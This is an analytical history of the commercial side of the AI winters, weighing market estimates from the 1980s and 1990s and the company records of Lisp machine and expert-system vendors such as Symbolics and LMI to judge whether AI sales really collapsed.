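# Whether the AI winters were real in commercial terms

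## The two winters, the objections to them, and what a commercial winter would be

An AI winter is a period when funding for artificial intelligence (AI) and interest in it fall sharply. Histories of the field usually count two, which Wikipedia's *AI winter* has dated to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993, and those dates have spread widely. In the usual account, AI failed both times as a business as well as a science: the money ran out, companies closed and customers went back to ordinary software. Some historians and practitioners disagree. One historian thinks the winter of the 1970s never happened, and several well-known researchers have argued that people were using AI everywhere all along without noticing.

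People who disagree about the AI winters are often talking about different quantities. A government agency can close a research programme in the same year that a software firm has its best results, and a factory can keep running a program long after the firm that sold it went bankrupt. Whether the winters were real in commercial terms therefore depends on which quantity has to fall for a period to count as a commercial winter.

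### The standard account

In 1973 the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill reported on AI to the Science Research Council, which funded British research. Lighthill supported work on industrial automation and on how brains function, but opposed funding the ambitious attempt to join the two in a new science of machine intelligence. In the standard account, British support for AI then collapsed and funders elsewhere began to ask harder questions. In the United States the main sponsor was the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, which reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world together. Congress restricted the agency to work with a military purpose, and it became DARPA. In 1974, according to Wikipedia, DARPA cancelled $3 million a year of speech research at Carnegie Mellon University.

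Money came back in the early 1980s, and this time a good deal of it was private. What attracted it was the expert system, a program that applies if-then rules, taken from human specialists, to a narrow task. An invented rule for a program that diagnoses faults in factory pumps might read:

> IF the outlet pressure is low AND the motor speed is normal AND no pipe is leaking, THEN suspect a worn seal.

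Another rule could use "suspect a worn seal" as one of its conditions, and recommend a replacement if the pump has also run for more than 5,000 hours. A separate part of the program, the inference engine, finds the rules that fit the facts of a case and chains them together until it reaches a conclusion. The rules came from interviews. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh describes how a "knowledge engineer" questioned a specialist, wrote candidate rules, ran them on test cases, and went back to the specialist whenever the program made a mistake.

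The inference engine contains nothing about pumps, so a developer can reuse it for something else. Researchers at Stanford did this with Mycin, a program for diagnosing blood infections. They kept its inference engine, called it Emycin, and loaded it with rules from other fields. An expert system without its rules, like Emycin, is called a shell. Vendors came to sell shells as tools for customers to build their own expert systems.

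Many of the more ambitious systems ran on Lisp machines, costly workstations built to run Lisp, the main AI programming language of the 1980s. The retrospective essay *The Lisp Machine* lists two small makers, Symbolics and Lisp Machines, Inc., followed by Xerox and Texas Instruments. Another firm, Integrated Inference Machines, entered late and at a very bad time, in 1986.

Shells and Lisp machines belonged to the merchant market, meaning the AI products and services that vendors sell to outside customers. XCON, the most famous expert system of the period, was a case of internal development, meaning AI systems that companies and agencies build for their own use. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed it for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which used it to turn customers' orders for VAX computers into configurations that the factory could build. XCON's first release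 had 480 rules.

Internal development produces no sales figures, only estimates of savings, which are unreliable. Haigh repeats DEC's boast that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year, while Wikipedia puts XCON's savings at $40 million over six years. According to the same article, corporations were spending over a billion dollars on AI by 1985, most of it on in-house AI departments. If that is even roughly right, vendors' accounts show only part of commercial AI at the height of the boom, though the in-house departments also bought shells and workstations.

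The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987 because general-purpose workstations from firms such as Sun Microsystems could now run Lisp well, and buyers had little reason to pay for special hardware. Shell vendors struggled because their customers discovered that a system meant to replace scarce experts needed new experts to maintain it. By 1989, Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining the rules and infrastructure of its internal expert systems, and few other companies could afford anything like that.

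Government funding shifted away from AI at about the same time. The Defense Department had begun the Strategic Computing Initiative, a large AI and computing programme, in 1983, amid alarm over Japan's state-backed Fifth Generation computer project. At the end of 1987 DARPA gave up the initiative's flagship project, a self-driving land vehicle, and it later redirected its computing research towards high-performance numerical machines. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, dismissed expert systems as "clever programming".

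These events had different causes, although the standard account treats them as one collapse. The causes matter when judging whether there was a commercial winter. A customer who stops buying Lisp machines because a cheaper computer runs the same Lisp program has not given up AI, even though the vendor is ruined just as if they had.

### The 1984 panel

The phrase "AI winter" was already in use before any of this happened. *Machinery of the Mind* (Johnson, 1984) described that year's convention of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, where companies such as Teknowledge and IntelliCorp filled an exhibition hall with some of the field's first commercial products. The convention also included a panel on whether the boom would end badly, and *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) printed the discussion.

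Drew McDermott of Yale opened by describing a worst case for five years ahead. (He had no connection with XCON, whose designer, John McDermott, sat on the same panel.) The Strategic Computing Initiative would collapse because its autonomous vehicles failed to roll, and Japan's Fifth Generation project would go nowhere. Every startup would fail, large companies such as Texas Instruments and Schlumberger would lose interest, and nobody would be able to get money for anything connected with AI. In this scenario, "Everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else." McDermott added that some people were calling this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war.

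Later writers tend to treat the panel as a prophecy. Wikipedia says that Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky warned business that disappointment "would certainly follow". But Minsky was not on the panel, which McDermott introduced, and McDermott thought the scenario unlikely, even in a milder form. Schank, also of Yale, was gloomier. He did not care what the press or the public believed, but he worried about big business. He said large corporations were staffing AI groups with people who had barely studied the subject. When those groups disappointed, their company presidents would complain at the level of the Secretary of Defense, and research money would suffer.

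The other speakers disagreed about what would fall. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a "shakeout" among makers of AI hardware and expert-system companies, with government funding holding steady or rising. John McDermott doubted that disappointed customers would leave; he thought they would become better informed. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University expected an "AI dusk" and thought that useful products would be only about a tenth AI, perhaps spinning off from the field altogether. Schank, who ran a startup as well as a laboratory, had likewise noticed that the more the founders learned about making products, the less those products looked like AI.

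In the middle of the boom, with the exhibition hall full, someone in the audience asked which expert systems were operating successfully, apart from R1 (also called XCON). John McDermott, a leading builder of expert systems, listed several, including ACE and the Drilling Advisor, but admitted not knowing how regularly the companies used them. DEC had four or five more systems, in narrower use.

### Two objections that are easy to confuse

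Haigh's objection concerns the 1970s. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh argues that the Science Research Council commissioned Lighthill's report to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh. Haigh finds it unclear how, or whether, an attack on one controversial laboratory set off an international collapse. The American restrictions arose from Vietnam-era worries about military power over universities and applied to science in general. DARPA's cuts hurt a few famous laboratories, whose people gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, but the wider field kept growing, judged by the membership of its main society.

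However, Haigh calls the late-1980s winter real and says it lasted two decades, so Haigh's account contradicts the claim that AI never had a commercial winter. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh describes a short-lived expert-system industry that collapsed, and contrasts it with relational databases, which also moved from laboratories into startups in those years but went on to produce Oracle. One qualification is that the slump may look different outside the United States and Britain, and talk about AI probably fell further than teaching and research did.

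The objection that bears on commerce is the continuity claim, which holds that the use of AI techniques and the revenue from them kept growing through the supposed winter, often under other names. Its best-known statement comes from Rodney Brooks, then director of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and a founder of the robot maker iRobot, in MIT Technology Review's *Lord of the Robots* (2002). Brooks called the idea that AI had failed a "stupid myth" and said AI was "everywhere around you every second of the day". His examples were software that tunes fuel injection in cars, systems that assign gates to arriving aircraft, the feature in Microsoft's programs that guesses when a user is writing a letter, animated crowds in films, and opponents in video games. A month later, Prospect's *There's more to AI than meets the eye* (2002) similarly called the products of AI research "surprisingly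 useful and widespread".

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the argument at more length in 2005, and in more commercial terms. He compared the AI winter to the dot-com bust of the early 2000s, when share prices collapsed but internet capacity and the dollar volume of online trade kept growing. He held that AI had also kept growing through its winter, with thousands of applications by then "deeply embedded in the infrastructure of every industry". According to TechRadar's *What will people do in the year 2050*, Kurzweil had already told the magazine Computerworld in 1991, in the middle of the supposed winter, that it was unfair to say AI had failed, since any part of the field that researchers mastered "ceases to be considered AI".

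These statements are weaker evidence about the years around 1990 than they sound. None of them includes a sales figure. Brooks was describing AI in 2002, and its wide use then doesn't show that it sold well around 1990. At least one of the examples arrived after the winter was supposed to be over. The letter-writing helper sounds like the animated assistant in Microsoft Office 97, which MIT Technology Review's *AI Reboots* (2002) identifies as Microsoft's first commercial use of the probabilistic models behind it. Kurzweil's remark does date from the right period, 1991, but it is about what people call things, not how much they were buying. Kurzweil also conceded that AI companies went bust in the 1980s when profits did not appear.

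Someone who believes the standard account can accept that AI was in wide use by the early 2000s and say that it had recovered. The continuity claim contradicts the idea of a commercial winter only in its stronger version, that sales and use kept growing through the years around 1990, so that is the version worth testing.

### Why the 1970s could not have had a commercial winter

Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, suggests that AI was so vulnerable to changes of mind at government agencies partly because, for its first few decades, it produced no technology with clear commercial potential that could have attracted other sponsors. Laboratories could lose their grants in the cuts of the 1970s, but there was hardly any industry to collapse, since vendors had little revenue and few customers. The question of a commercial winter is therefore about the late 1980s and early 1990s.

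Size matters for the later period too. Software Memories' *AI memories*, a recollection by someone who was involved with AI vendors in the 1980s, says the expert systems business "never grew to be very large" but attracted undue attention. If that is right, the winter was a severe event in a small industry, whose investors could lose nearly everything with little effect on the rest of the computer business.

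### Five things that can fall

Sources disagree about when the winter happened. MIT Technology Review in 2002 applied the phrase "A.I. winter" to the mid-1970s through the mid-1980s, which includes several of the best years of the expert-system boom, while Haigh describes the later winter as lasting two decades. This report uses 1987–1995, which covers the later winter as usually dated, plus two years for slow effects such as expiring contracts. Five different things could have fallen in that period.

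A handful of officials can quickly change research funding, the money that governments, foundations and companies spend on AI research. When Brooks took over the MIT laboratory in the late 1990s, the Defense Department was paying for 95 percent of its research, as Brooks told MIT Technology Review. A cut to a budget like that would be a disaster for the laboratory, but it would be almost no evidence of whether banks or factories were buying software.

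Vendor revenue is the merchant market's annual sales. Vendor profit shows whether the sellers earned more than they spent, and investor returns show whether the people who financed them got their money back. Sales can grow for years while most firms lose money, if too many compete for the same customers or if prices are falling.

Operational use means the number of systems in regular use, excluding prototypes and trials. It can differ from revenue in either direction, because a customer may buy a shell and never finish a system with it, or may run a finished system for a decade without paying the original vendor again.

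The last measure is how often companies, researchers and journalists use the term "artificial intelligence" for what they make or describe. Drew McDermott imagined researchers hurriedly renaming their projects, which would lower this measure even if they kept doing the same work.

The two accounts imply different things about these measures, though less often than one might expect.

| Measure | Standard account, 1987–1995 | Continuity claim, 1987–1995 |
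|---|---|---|
| Research funding | Falls sharply from about 1987–88 | No clear prediction; a fall would be compatible |
| Vendor revenue | Falls and stays low, with no comparable growth under other names | Keeps growing once renamed products are counted, even if Lisp machines disappear |
| Vendor profit and investor returns | Widespread losses and failures | No clear prediction; losses would be compatible, as in the dot-com bust |
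| Operational use | Organisations abandon systems and start few new ones | The number of working systems keeps rising |
| Use of the name "AI" | Falls because the activity falls | Falls while the activity continues |

Much of the evidence people usually cite cannot settle this argument. Bankruptcies among AI companies and the end of a DARPA programme are consistent with both accounts. So is a drop in the use of the phrase "artificial intelligence", unless somebody can show what happened to the work it described. The disagreement is almost entirely about vendor revenue and operational use.

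Whether commercial AI continued through the winters depends on what counts as AI. If only products sold as "AI" count, the continuity claim fails by definition, because relabelling (selling the same technique or product under a different name) would look like a collapse. The claim can hardly fail if anything containing an if-then rule counts, since the whole software industry was growing. A fair test has to follow particular techniques and products from before 1987 and count them under later names only if they are recognisably the same thing.

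Once a vendor builds an AI technique into a larger product (absorption), the technique no longer has its own price or sales figure. Systems that companies built for their own use never had sales figures. In both cases, revenue data, however good, cannot show which of the two accounts is right, and the only evidence left is whether people kept using the systems.

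## Market estimates: how much AI was sold from 1983 to the early 2000s

Nobody seems to have kept regular official statistics on vendor revenue, though it ought to be the easiest of the five measures to check. The nearest thing is a single survey, the US Department of Commerce's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* (1994), which itself reported that "Statistical tracking of AI is inadequate to develop informed policy options." Most of the other figures come from research firms, whose readers were largely companies that hoped to make money from AI. Some of these firms charged about $1,000 to $4,000 a copy for their reports.

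Most of the problems with the estimates arise because these firms disagreed about what counted as AI and whether to include hardware.

### Estimates from the boom

One of the earliest estimates came from International Resource Development (IRD), a market research firm in Connecticut. Laws (1983), in *IRD Report*, reprinted a magazine notice of it. IRD expected revenue from all AI hardware, software and services to be $70 million in 1983 and to reach $8 billion within ten years, growth of about 61 percent a year. The notice does not include IRD's counting method. In it, Dave Ledecky, of IRD's research staff, suggested that AI might eventually leave hospitals half-empty by showing that some operations were unnecessary.

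INPUT, which sold research to the software and computer-services industry, described its methods more fully. For its report *Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990* (1985), its staff interviewed specialised AI vendors in depth, talked to larger hardware and services companies, and went through more than twenty periodicals, newspapers and government reports. They estimated that $65 million of AI applications were delivered in 1984 and $115 million in 1985.

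The total covered expert systems, shells, AI programming languages, a little speech understanding, and natural language systems, which let people question a computer in ordinary English. INPUT counted these whether they were sold as software, services or ready-to-run turnkey systems. It excluded Lisp machines sold on their own. It also excluded robots and machine vision, partly because it thought commercial vision systems usually worked by pattern matching "rather than AI methods". In 1985, in the middle of the boom, more than half of the total, $68 million, was professional services, meaning work done for clients. Packaged products were a much smaller part.

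A year later, INPUT studied the European market in *Artificial Intelligence* (1986). Its researchers telephoned 127 computer users in France, Britain and West Germany, and contacted 52 vendors in those countries and Italy. They estimated the four countries' 1986 spending on AI software and services at nearly $80 million. INPUT pointed to the governments and large computer companies investing in AI, and reasoned that either AI had "a serious commercial future" or all of these organisations had "wasted a lot of money".

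### Counting after the slump

By 1988 the researchers were less optimistic. *Expert systems* (Johnson, Hewett and colleagues, 1988), an extract from a report by the London research firm Ovum, said the business had been through "a terrible period in 1987-88". Its breakdown of product sales by price shows that in 1987, sales of tools costing $3,000 to $10,000 a copy overtook sales of tools costing $30,000 to $100,000. Big companies would not buy multiple copies of a $50,000 program that only one person could use at a time. Ovum still expected a "second wave", in which the sector would grow at over 30 percent a year well into the 1990s.

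Of those who estimated the market, Paul Harmon was the most open about how rough his figures were. He edited a monthly newsletter, *Expert Systems Strategies*, and began each year with a review of the American market. For Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), he asked vendors about their sales, customers and staff, asked selected users what they had bought, and then "massaged" the data until it looked more or less consistent. "We don't believe that any specific number is correct," he wrote, though he stood by the overall picture. Earlier figures had usually turned out a little high. Many vendors who had readily helped before were reluctant this time, partly because several had had a worse year than they expected.

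| Expert-system tools sold in the US | Revenue 1988 | Revenue 1989 | Harmon's forecast for 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small tools for PCs and Macintoshes, about $100 to $1,000 | $11m | $6.5m | 70,000 copies; not reached |
| Mid-sized tools, $2,500 to $25,000 | $23.5m | about $30m | 7,000 copies; about 4,500 sold |
| Mainframe tools | $11m | about $22m | $25m and 400 copies; 237 sold |
| Tools written in Lisp | $20m | $22.5m | $23m and 1,100 copies; 970 sold |
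| Tools for one problem or industry | $3m | $6m (very unreliable) | $6m and 200 copies; more than 200 sold |

The market was growing, but more slowly than Harmon, a well-informed observer, had expected a year earlier. Part of his error came from his starting figure. He had believed that vendors sold 4,500 mid-sized tools in 1988, but cut the figure to 3,500 after realising that some of those sales were European.

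Revenue also diverged from the number of copies. Mainframe revenue doubled while the number of copies rose by about a third. Revenue from cheap products fell by about 40 percent in a year when the leading one, VP-Expert, doubled its cumulative sales to some 60,000 copies. VP-Expert cost $249, often less after discounts, and many copies went to schools.

The figures for mid-sized tools above come from Harmon's text, but the article's summary table lists $22.5 million for 1988, $23.5 million for 1989 and a projected $30 million for 1990. Someone seems to have entered these numbers one column too late. The table's totals are $67.5 million for 1988 and $80.5 million for 1989, growth of 19 percent. With the figures from the text, the totals are $68.5 million and $87 million, growth of 27 percent.

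These totals leave out finished applications, which Harmon did not try to count, and consulting, from which most vendors earned a good deal. Adding 30 percent for consulting, Harmon put vendors' income at $87.8 million in 1988 and $104.7 million in 1989. Ordinary software houses probably earned another $20 million or more from expert-system work.

As the newsletter was going to press, a new Ovum report on the same market arrived, with figures about twice as large. Harmon suspected that Ovum had overlooked discounts and site licences, under which a company pays one fee and installs many copies. That may well be right, but if two careful observers can differ by a factor of two, nobody can detect growth of 20 percent by comparing one observer's figure for one year with the other's figure for the next.

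### What the Commerce Department counted

The Commerce Department surveyed the AI industry because Congress wanted reports on technologies that weapons and economic competitiveness depended on. Its Office of Industrial Resource Administration sent out a questionnaire and consulted experts. Thirty-four companies and 22 universities answered a question about how the United States compared with other countries.

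The Commerce assessment estimated the 1993 world market at about $900 million, of which roughly $600 million was North American. Slightly over $200 million of the North American figure was merchant sales and licence fees. The remaining $400 million or so was mostly internal development, so the $900 million is not an ordinary sales figure.

Expert systems, which the assessment calls knowledge-based systems, made up $350 million of the North American market. Vendors sold $150 million of that, corporations developed $171 million internally, and about $30 million was off-the-shelf systems and components embedded in other products. Neural networks and fuzzy logic together made up another $150 million, of which vendors earned only about $32 million. Neural networks learn to recognise patterns from examples, while fuzzy logic reasons with degrees of truth and had become popular for controlling washing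 machines and camcorders. Natural language systems added $64 million.

The itemised vendor sales come to $182 million, so a merchant total of slightly over $200 million is plausible if natural-language vendors accounted for most of the rest. However, the assessment puts the merchant market at a third of the North American total in one place and at a third of the world total, which would be $300 million, in another.

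The most important finding for the continuity claim is that merchant revenues "more than doubled" between 1988 and 1993. If that is true, AI vendors' sales grew that much during years that the standard account describes as an AI winter.

### How fast is a doubling?

Merchant revenue more than doubled in five years, so it grew by at least about 15 percent a year on average. If it had grown to two and a half times its initial level, the rate would be 20 percent. US consumer prices rose by about 22 percent over the same period, so a doubling of revenue would mean growth of roughly 10 percent a year after inflation.

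This growth was fairly ordinary for a software business around 1990, though it would have been astonishing for a declining industry. In *1991 U.S. Information Services Industry* (1991), from about the middle of the period, INPUT expected the US market to grow by 13 percent for systems software and 12 percent for applications software. Publicly traded systems software companies had increased their worldwide revenue by 25 percent, and applications software companies by 21 percent. AI vendors probably grew a little faster than the US software market and more slowly than the listed software companies.

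AI sales were also tiny compared with the wider information services industry. INPUT's *Industry Sector/Cross-Industry Markets, 1988-1993* (1988) put all US spending on information services, a category much broader than packaged software, at $79.5 billion in 1988, up 18 percent in a year. If merchant AI revenue was about $100 million in 1988, as a doubling to $200 million implies, it was about 0.13 percent of that spending. A successful new product normally grows faster than the industry around it for years, but AI seems only to have kept pace.

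### 1988 was a bad year to start from

Growth rates depend heavily on the starting year, and 1988 came straight after a slump. Horton (1988), in *Re: Symbolics stock*, reposted a May 1988 article by Glenn Zorpette that describes business in Lisp machines as brisk "until a year and a half ago", or about the end of 1986. In December 1990, Harmon's newsletter dated the American shakeout among tool vendors to 1987–89.

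Suppose merchant revenue fell by a quarter between 1986 and 1988, from $133 million to $100 million, and then doubled by 1993. Growth would be 15 percent a year measured from 1988, but 6 percent measured from 1986, or about 2 percent after inflation. The size of the fall is hypothetical, because neither the Commerce finding nor Harmon's totals reach back to 1986. This gap is serious because the standard account puts the collapse in exactly the two years before these figures begin. The figures can show a recovery, but not whether the fall before it was large.

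The survey method may also overstate growth. The Commerce assessment notes that vendors "came and went by the dozens", and a company that sold shells in 1988 and closed in 1990 could not have answered a questionnaire a few years later. Unless the officials included such companies some other way, their estimate for 1988 is too low. Survey respondents earned just over $224 million in 1989–92. If the whole merchant market was growing steadily from $100 million to $200 million, it took in about $575 million in those four years. Respondents would then account for roughly two-fifths of the total, and the officials would have had to estimate the rest.

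Harmon's figures give the Commerce finding some support. Harmon put the 1988 income of American expert-system vendors alone at $87.8 million, close to what the finding requires. But if Ovum was right and the market was twice as large as Harmon estimated, merchant revenue was already near $200 million in 1989 and had hardly grown by 1993. Harmon's explanation of why Ovum's figures were probably too high is convincing, but the case for the doubling depends on it more than is ideal.

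### Whether Lisp machines are in the total

The Commerce assessment almost certainly does not count Lisp machines. It defines AI as "highly engineered computer software programs", and the tools it lists are all software.

This matters because Lisp machines were a large part of the business. According to the article that Horton reposted, Symbolics alone had sales of $104 million in its 1987 fiscal year, more than Harmon's estimate for all American expert-system tool vendors in 1988, including consulting. Texas Instruments and Xerox also sold Lisp machines. Lisp machine sales were already falling by 1988, and no total for that year is available, so the table uses a range of guesses to show how that total affects the change in combined hardware and software sales from 1988 to 1993. It assumes that software vendors took in $100 million in 1988 and $200 million in 1993, and that Lisp machine sales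 had fallen to almost nothing by 1993.

| Lisp machine sales in 1988 | All merchant sales, 1988 | All merchant sales, 1993 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | $100m | $200m | 15% |
| $50m | $150m | $200m | 6% |
| $100m | $200m | $200m | 0% |
| $150m | $250m | $200m | −4% |

If hardware is included, the doubling shrinks to modest growth or disappears. For someone who had invested in the whole AI industry, as people understood it in 1986, the next few years would not have matched the Commerce Department's description.

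But many Lisp machine users had moved to workstations from Sun, which nobody counts as AI. Roberts (1989), in *Suns and AI, an article FYI*, quoted a passage from another trade newsletter, the Spang Robinson Report, in which Sun attributed 5 percent of its revenue to AI-related sales. Sun's sales had passed $1 billion a year by then, so 5 percent would be more than $50 million, enough to replace a good part of what Symbolics was losing. The figure is Sun's own, and a company selling general-purpose computers has good reason to overstate how much its customers use them for AI. Harmon also reported that IBM, DEC and Sun had come to see expert systems as one of the more promising ways to sell hardware.

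A consistent comparison of 1988 and 1993 counts the computers people used for AI in both years or in neither. Counting Symbolics machines in 1988 but leaving out Sun machines in 1993 creates an artificial collapse in the figures. Comparing only software sales is a fairer way to judge demand, but it doesn't show how the companies that sold AI in 1986 fared.

### Why $900 million and $11.9 billion do not make a trend

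The most impressive growth figure in this literature comes from comparing two unrelated numbers. In *Artificial intelligence*, a column for the trade magazine KMWorld, McKellar compared the Commerce Department's figure of $900 million for 1993 with an estimate of $11.9 billion for 2002 by the market research firm BCC, and commented, "What a difference a decade makes". By this comparison, the market would have grown thirteenfold in nine years, or 33 percent a year. If that were right, the continuity claim would need little further support for the years after 1993.

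BCC counted a different set of technologies from the Commerce Department. Its five were expert systems, neural networks, belief networks (which calculate with probabilities), software agents and decision support systems. The Commerce Department's main groups were expert systems, neural networks, fuzzy logic and natural language. Decision support can cover a good deal of ordinary business software, which could account for a large part of the difference between the two estimates.

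BCC's growth forecast shows the mismatch between its definition of the market and the Commerce Department's. BCC expected the market, as it defined it, to grow by 12.2 percent a year from 2002 to 2007. If the market had also grown at that rate from 1993 to 2002, it would have been about $4.2 billion in 1993 by BCC's definition, more than four times the Commerce Department's figure for that year. The alternative is that the market grew by 33 percent a year for nine years, through the dot-com bust, and that growth then dropped to 12 percent just as BCC began to measure it.

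Products that contain only some AI make the market harder still to measure. BCC expected the strongest growth to come from adding AI to existing applications, such as software for managing customer relationships. Suppose a bank pays $500,000 for such a package, and AI techniques do about a tenth of the work, the share that B. Chandrasekaran guessed at on the 1984 panel. An analyst could record the sale as $500,000 of AI or as $50,000, or could reasonably leave it out if the AI has no separate price. The first two figures differ by a factor of ten, which is close to the factor of thirteen between the 1993 and 2002 estimates.

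So the jump to $11.9 billion may include a lot of real growth, but nobody can tell how much. The same problem affects any comparison between IRD's $70 million for 1983, which includes hardware, and later estimates.

### The forecasts were wrong by more than definitions can explain

Differences in definition don't explain why the forecasts were too high. In the table below, the later estimate usually covers a broader market than the forecast beside it, or comes from a later year, so the comparison favours the forecaster.

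| Forecast | What it predicted | A later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| IRD, 1983 | $8 billion of AI hardware, software and services by 1993 | $900m worldwide in 1993, including internal development but apparently not hardware |
| INPUT, 1985 | $885m of AI software and services in 1990 | Slightly over $200m of North American merchant sales in 1993 |
| INPUT, 1986 | Over $800m in four European countries by 1991 | About $300m everywhere outside North America in 1993, including internal development |
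| Ovum, 1988 | Over 30% growth a year well into the 1990s | About 15% a year for merchant sales, 1988–93 |

INPUT's forecast for 1990 is almost the same as the Commerce Department's estimate for the whole world three years later, which includes the systems companies built for themselves. Harmon's one-year forecasts were much closer, but in January 1990 Harmon also announced that "the AI winter is over" and predicted that, with the weaker vendors gone, the survivors would have some prosperous years, led by mainframe tools. According to the Commerce assessment, AI vendors instead lost money in most of the next few years, much of it because the mainframe business collapsed.

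Brad Allen, who had worked at the expert-system company Inference, recalled at a meeting of veterans recorded in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018) that the company was taking in a million dollars a month within a month of shipping its product. "But it was an illusion because it was all early adopters", he said. The federal government was spending heavily, and organisations were buying one or two copies to find out what expert systems could do. Once they knew, many decided that the product was too expensive or that they could do the work themselves. An analyst who saw vendors' sales nearly doubling in 1985 and projected that growth forward was relying on trial purchases that might not lead to repeat orders.

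INPUT had become more cautious by the end of the decade. Its 1985 report had a page headed "A.I. Market Exploding". *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (White 1989), which presented INPUT's newest research on expert systems to an executive conference in October 1989, gave no dollar forecast. Its slide on users' future plans contained only the word "uncertain".

The size of these errors may explain why people who were there remember a collapse in years when revenue was apparently rising. At the 2018 meeting, Harmon said that "the whole market faded at about the same time" for sellers of both PC and mainframe tools. Burt Grad, the moderator, compared expert systems with relational databases and told the founders, "The industry grew. Yours didn't." Taken literally, this contradicts the Commerce Department. But a company that has hired staff and raised money expecting 50 percent growth is in deep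 trouble at 15 percent, and its founders would be unlikely to remember those years as a success.

### What a sales estimate leaves out

The estimates fit a short, sharp fall in vendor revenue followed by moderate growth better than they fit either the standard account or the continuity claim. The standard account implies that revenue fell and stayed low, but AI software revenue probably did not stay low. Harmon's figures and the Commerce Department's, which come from different methods, both show growth after 1988, and the winter is usually said to have lasted until about 1993. The strong version of the continuity claim requires revenue to have grown throughout. Nothing here supports that for 1987 and 1988, when Ovum saw losses and cutbacks across the industry and Symbolics was losing customers to cheaper machines.

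The estimates don't measure how much AI people were using, which could easily have grown faster or slower than sales. Prices were falling. Harmon expected a new product, Level5 Object, to bring the price of a good mid-sized tool down to $1,000, when most tools of that kind cost between $5,000 and $8,000. At that price vendors would have to sell at least five times as many copies to keep their revenue level. Some suppliers charged nothing. According to Johnson and colleagues, Olivetti preferred to give its expert-system products away to substantial customers, which added to use but not to the market's dollar value.

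Internal development is the largest gap in these estimates. It made up nearly two-thirds of the American market in the Commerce assessment, which has no corresponding figure for 1988, so the doubling applies only to vendors' sales, the smaller part. The whole market could have shrunk over those five years if companies were abandoning their own systems. It could also have grown much faster than 15 percent a year if Allen was right that customers stopped buying to do the work in-house.

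## Company accounts: growing sales, losses and failed firms

The American AI market seems to have doubled in size between 1988 and 1993 while most of its vendors lost money. Phillips (1999) followed thirteen of these firms from their founding to the end of the 1990s in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, an MIT thesis based on press reports, an earlier book about the industry and more than twenty interviews. By 1999 three of the thirteen had gone bankrupt, and a fourth, Lucid, had closed and sold its products to other companies. The other nine still existed, either on their own or inside a larger company. That isn't a bad survival rate for startups, but few of the firms seem to have earned a steady profit.

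### The makers of Lisp machines

Symbolics grew out of MIT's AI laboratory in 1980 and became the largest company in AI. *Symbolics, Inc*, a history of the company by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, gives its revenue for the three fiscal years around its peak, each ending around June.

| Fiscal year | Products | Services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $101.6m | $12.6m | $114.2m |
| 1987 | $82.1m | $21.6m | $103.7m |
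| 1988 | $55.6m | $25.5m | $81.1m |

Symbolics' product sales fell by 45 percent in two years, while its service revenue doubled, with growth in training and consulting. Customers were buying far fewer new machines, but many were presumably still using the ones they had and paying Symbolics for help. Given these figures, and since Texas Instruments and Xerox also sold Lisp machines, the lowest of the earlier guesses for total Lisp machine sales in 1988, $50 million, looks too low.

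Symbolics's business declined very quickly. The Los Angeles Times, in *Symbolics Lays Off 40 Workers in Chatsworth*, described the company as "booming" the year before it laid off 160 people in January 1987. According to Tech Monitor, this was 17 percent of the workforce, which implies that Symbolics had employed about 940 people. It had lost $18.1 million, including special charges, in one quarter of 1986, and more than $25 million over the fiscal year. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that by January 1988 it had 730 employees and was about to lay off another tenth of them.

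The cuts produced a small profit that autumn, $415,000 in one quarter. The Los Angeles Times' *Symbolics Posts Profit for 1st Time in 2 Years* reports revenue of $16.3 million for that quarter, about the same as a year earlier. But the newspaper had previously reported $24 million for the year-earlier quarter, so the later article's figures may leave out services.

Symbolics had made several expensive mistakes. According to Phillips, in 1986 it signed ten-year leases on offices in Massachusetts and Los Angeles that it turned out not to need. The company interviewed more than forty candidates for chief executive without hiring any. The board then brought in Brian Sear to run operations. Sear wanted to sell the software separately from the machines and reach a broader market, while Russell Noftsker, a founder, wanted to concentrate on expensive machines for specialists. In January 1988 the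 board forced both of them out.

Symbolics filed for bankruptcy on January 27, 1993. In a later filing, Symbolics (1996) reported that it had sold almost everything it owned for about $535,000. Its creditors had claimed more than $12 million. The remaining cash, about $777,000, was only enough for some employees' claims, taxes and the costs of the bankruptcy, mostly lawyers' fees. Ordinary creditors and shareholders got nothing. Venture investors had put more than $70 million into Symbolics, though anyone who sold soon after it went public in 1984 may have done well.

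Lisp Machines, Inc. (LMI), the other company from the MIT laboratory, was in trouble long before the AI winter. Its founder, Richard Greenblatt, wanted to pay for growth out of sales, without outside investors. In *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*, Weinreb called this "totally unrealistic" for a hardware manufacturer, though he was a founder of Symbolics and so not a neutral witness. LMI built its first machines by hand and had sold only twenty-three by the end of 1983. It eventually took $40 million from investors. Its sales were $10 million in 1984, but by the summer of 1985 it had not made a profit since 1980.

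LMI went bankrupt in April 1987, about when the Lisp machine market is usually said to have collapsed. But LMI had been losing customers to Symbolics since 1985, and Texas Instruments was undercutting both companies. Some of its troubles therefore came from competition in a market that was still growing.

The LMI team behind PICON, an expert system for controlling industrial processes, did much better after leaving in the summer of 1986 to found Gensym. By 1999 Gensym had more than 250 employees and annual revenue of $35 million. Phillips gives LMI 13 percent of a $200 million market in 1986, which would be about $26 million, so Gensym had become larger than LMI had been in 1986. Even so, Gensym's shares were worth only about a quarter of their original price.

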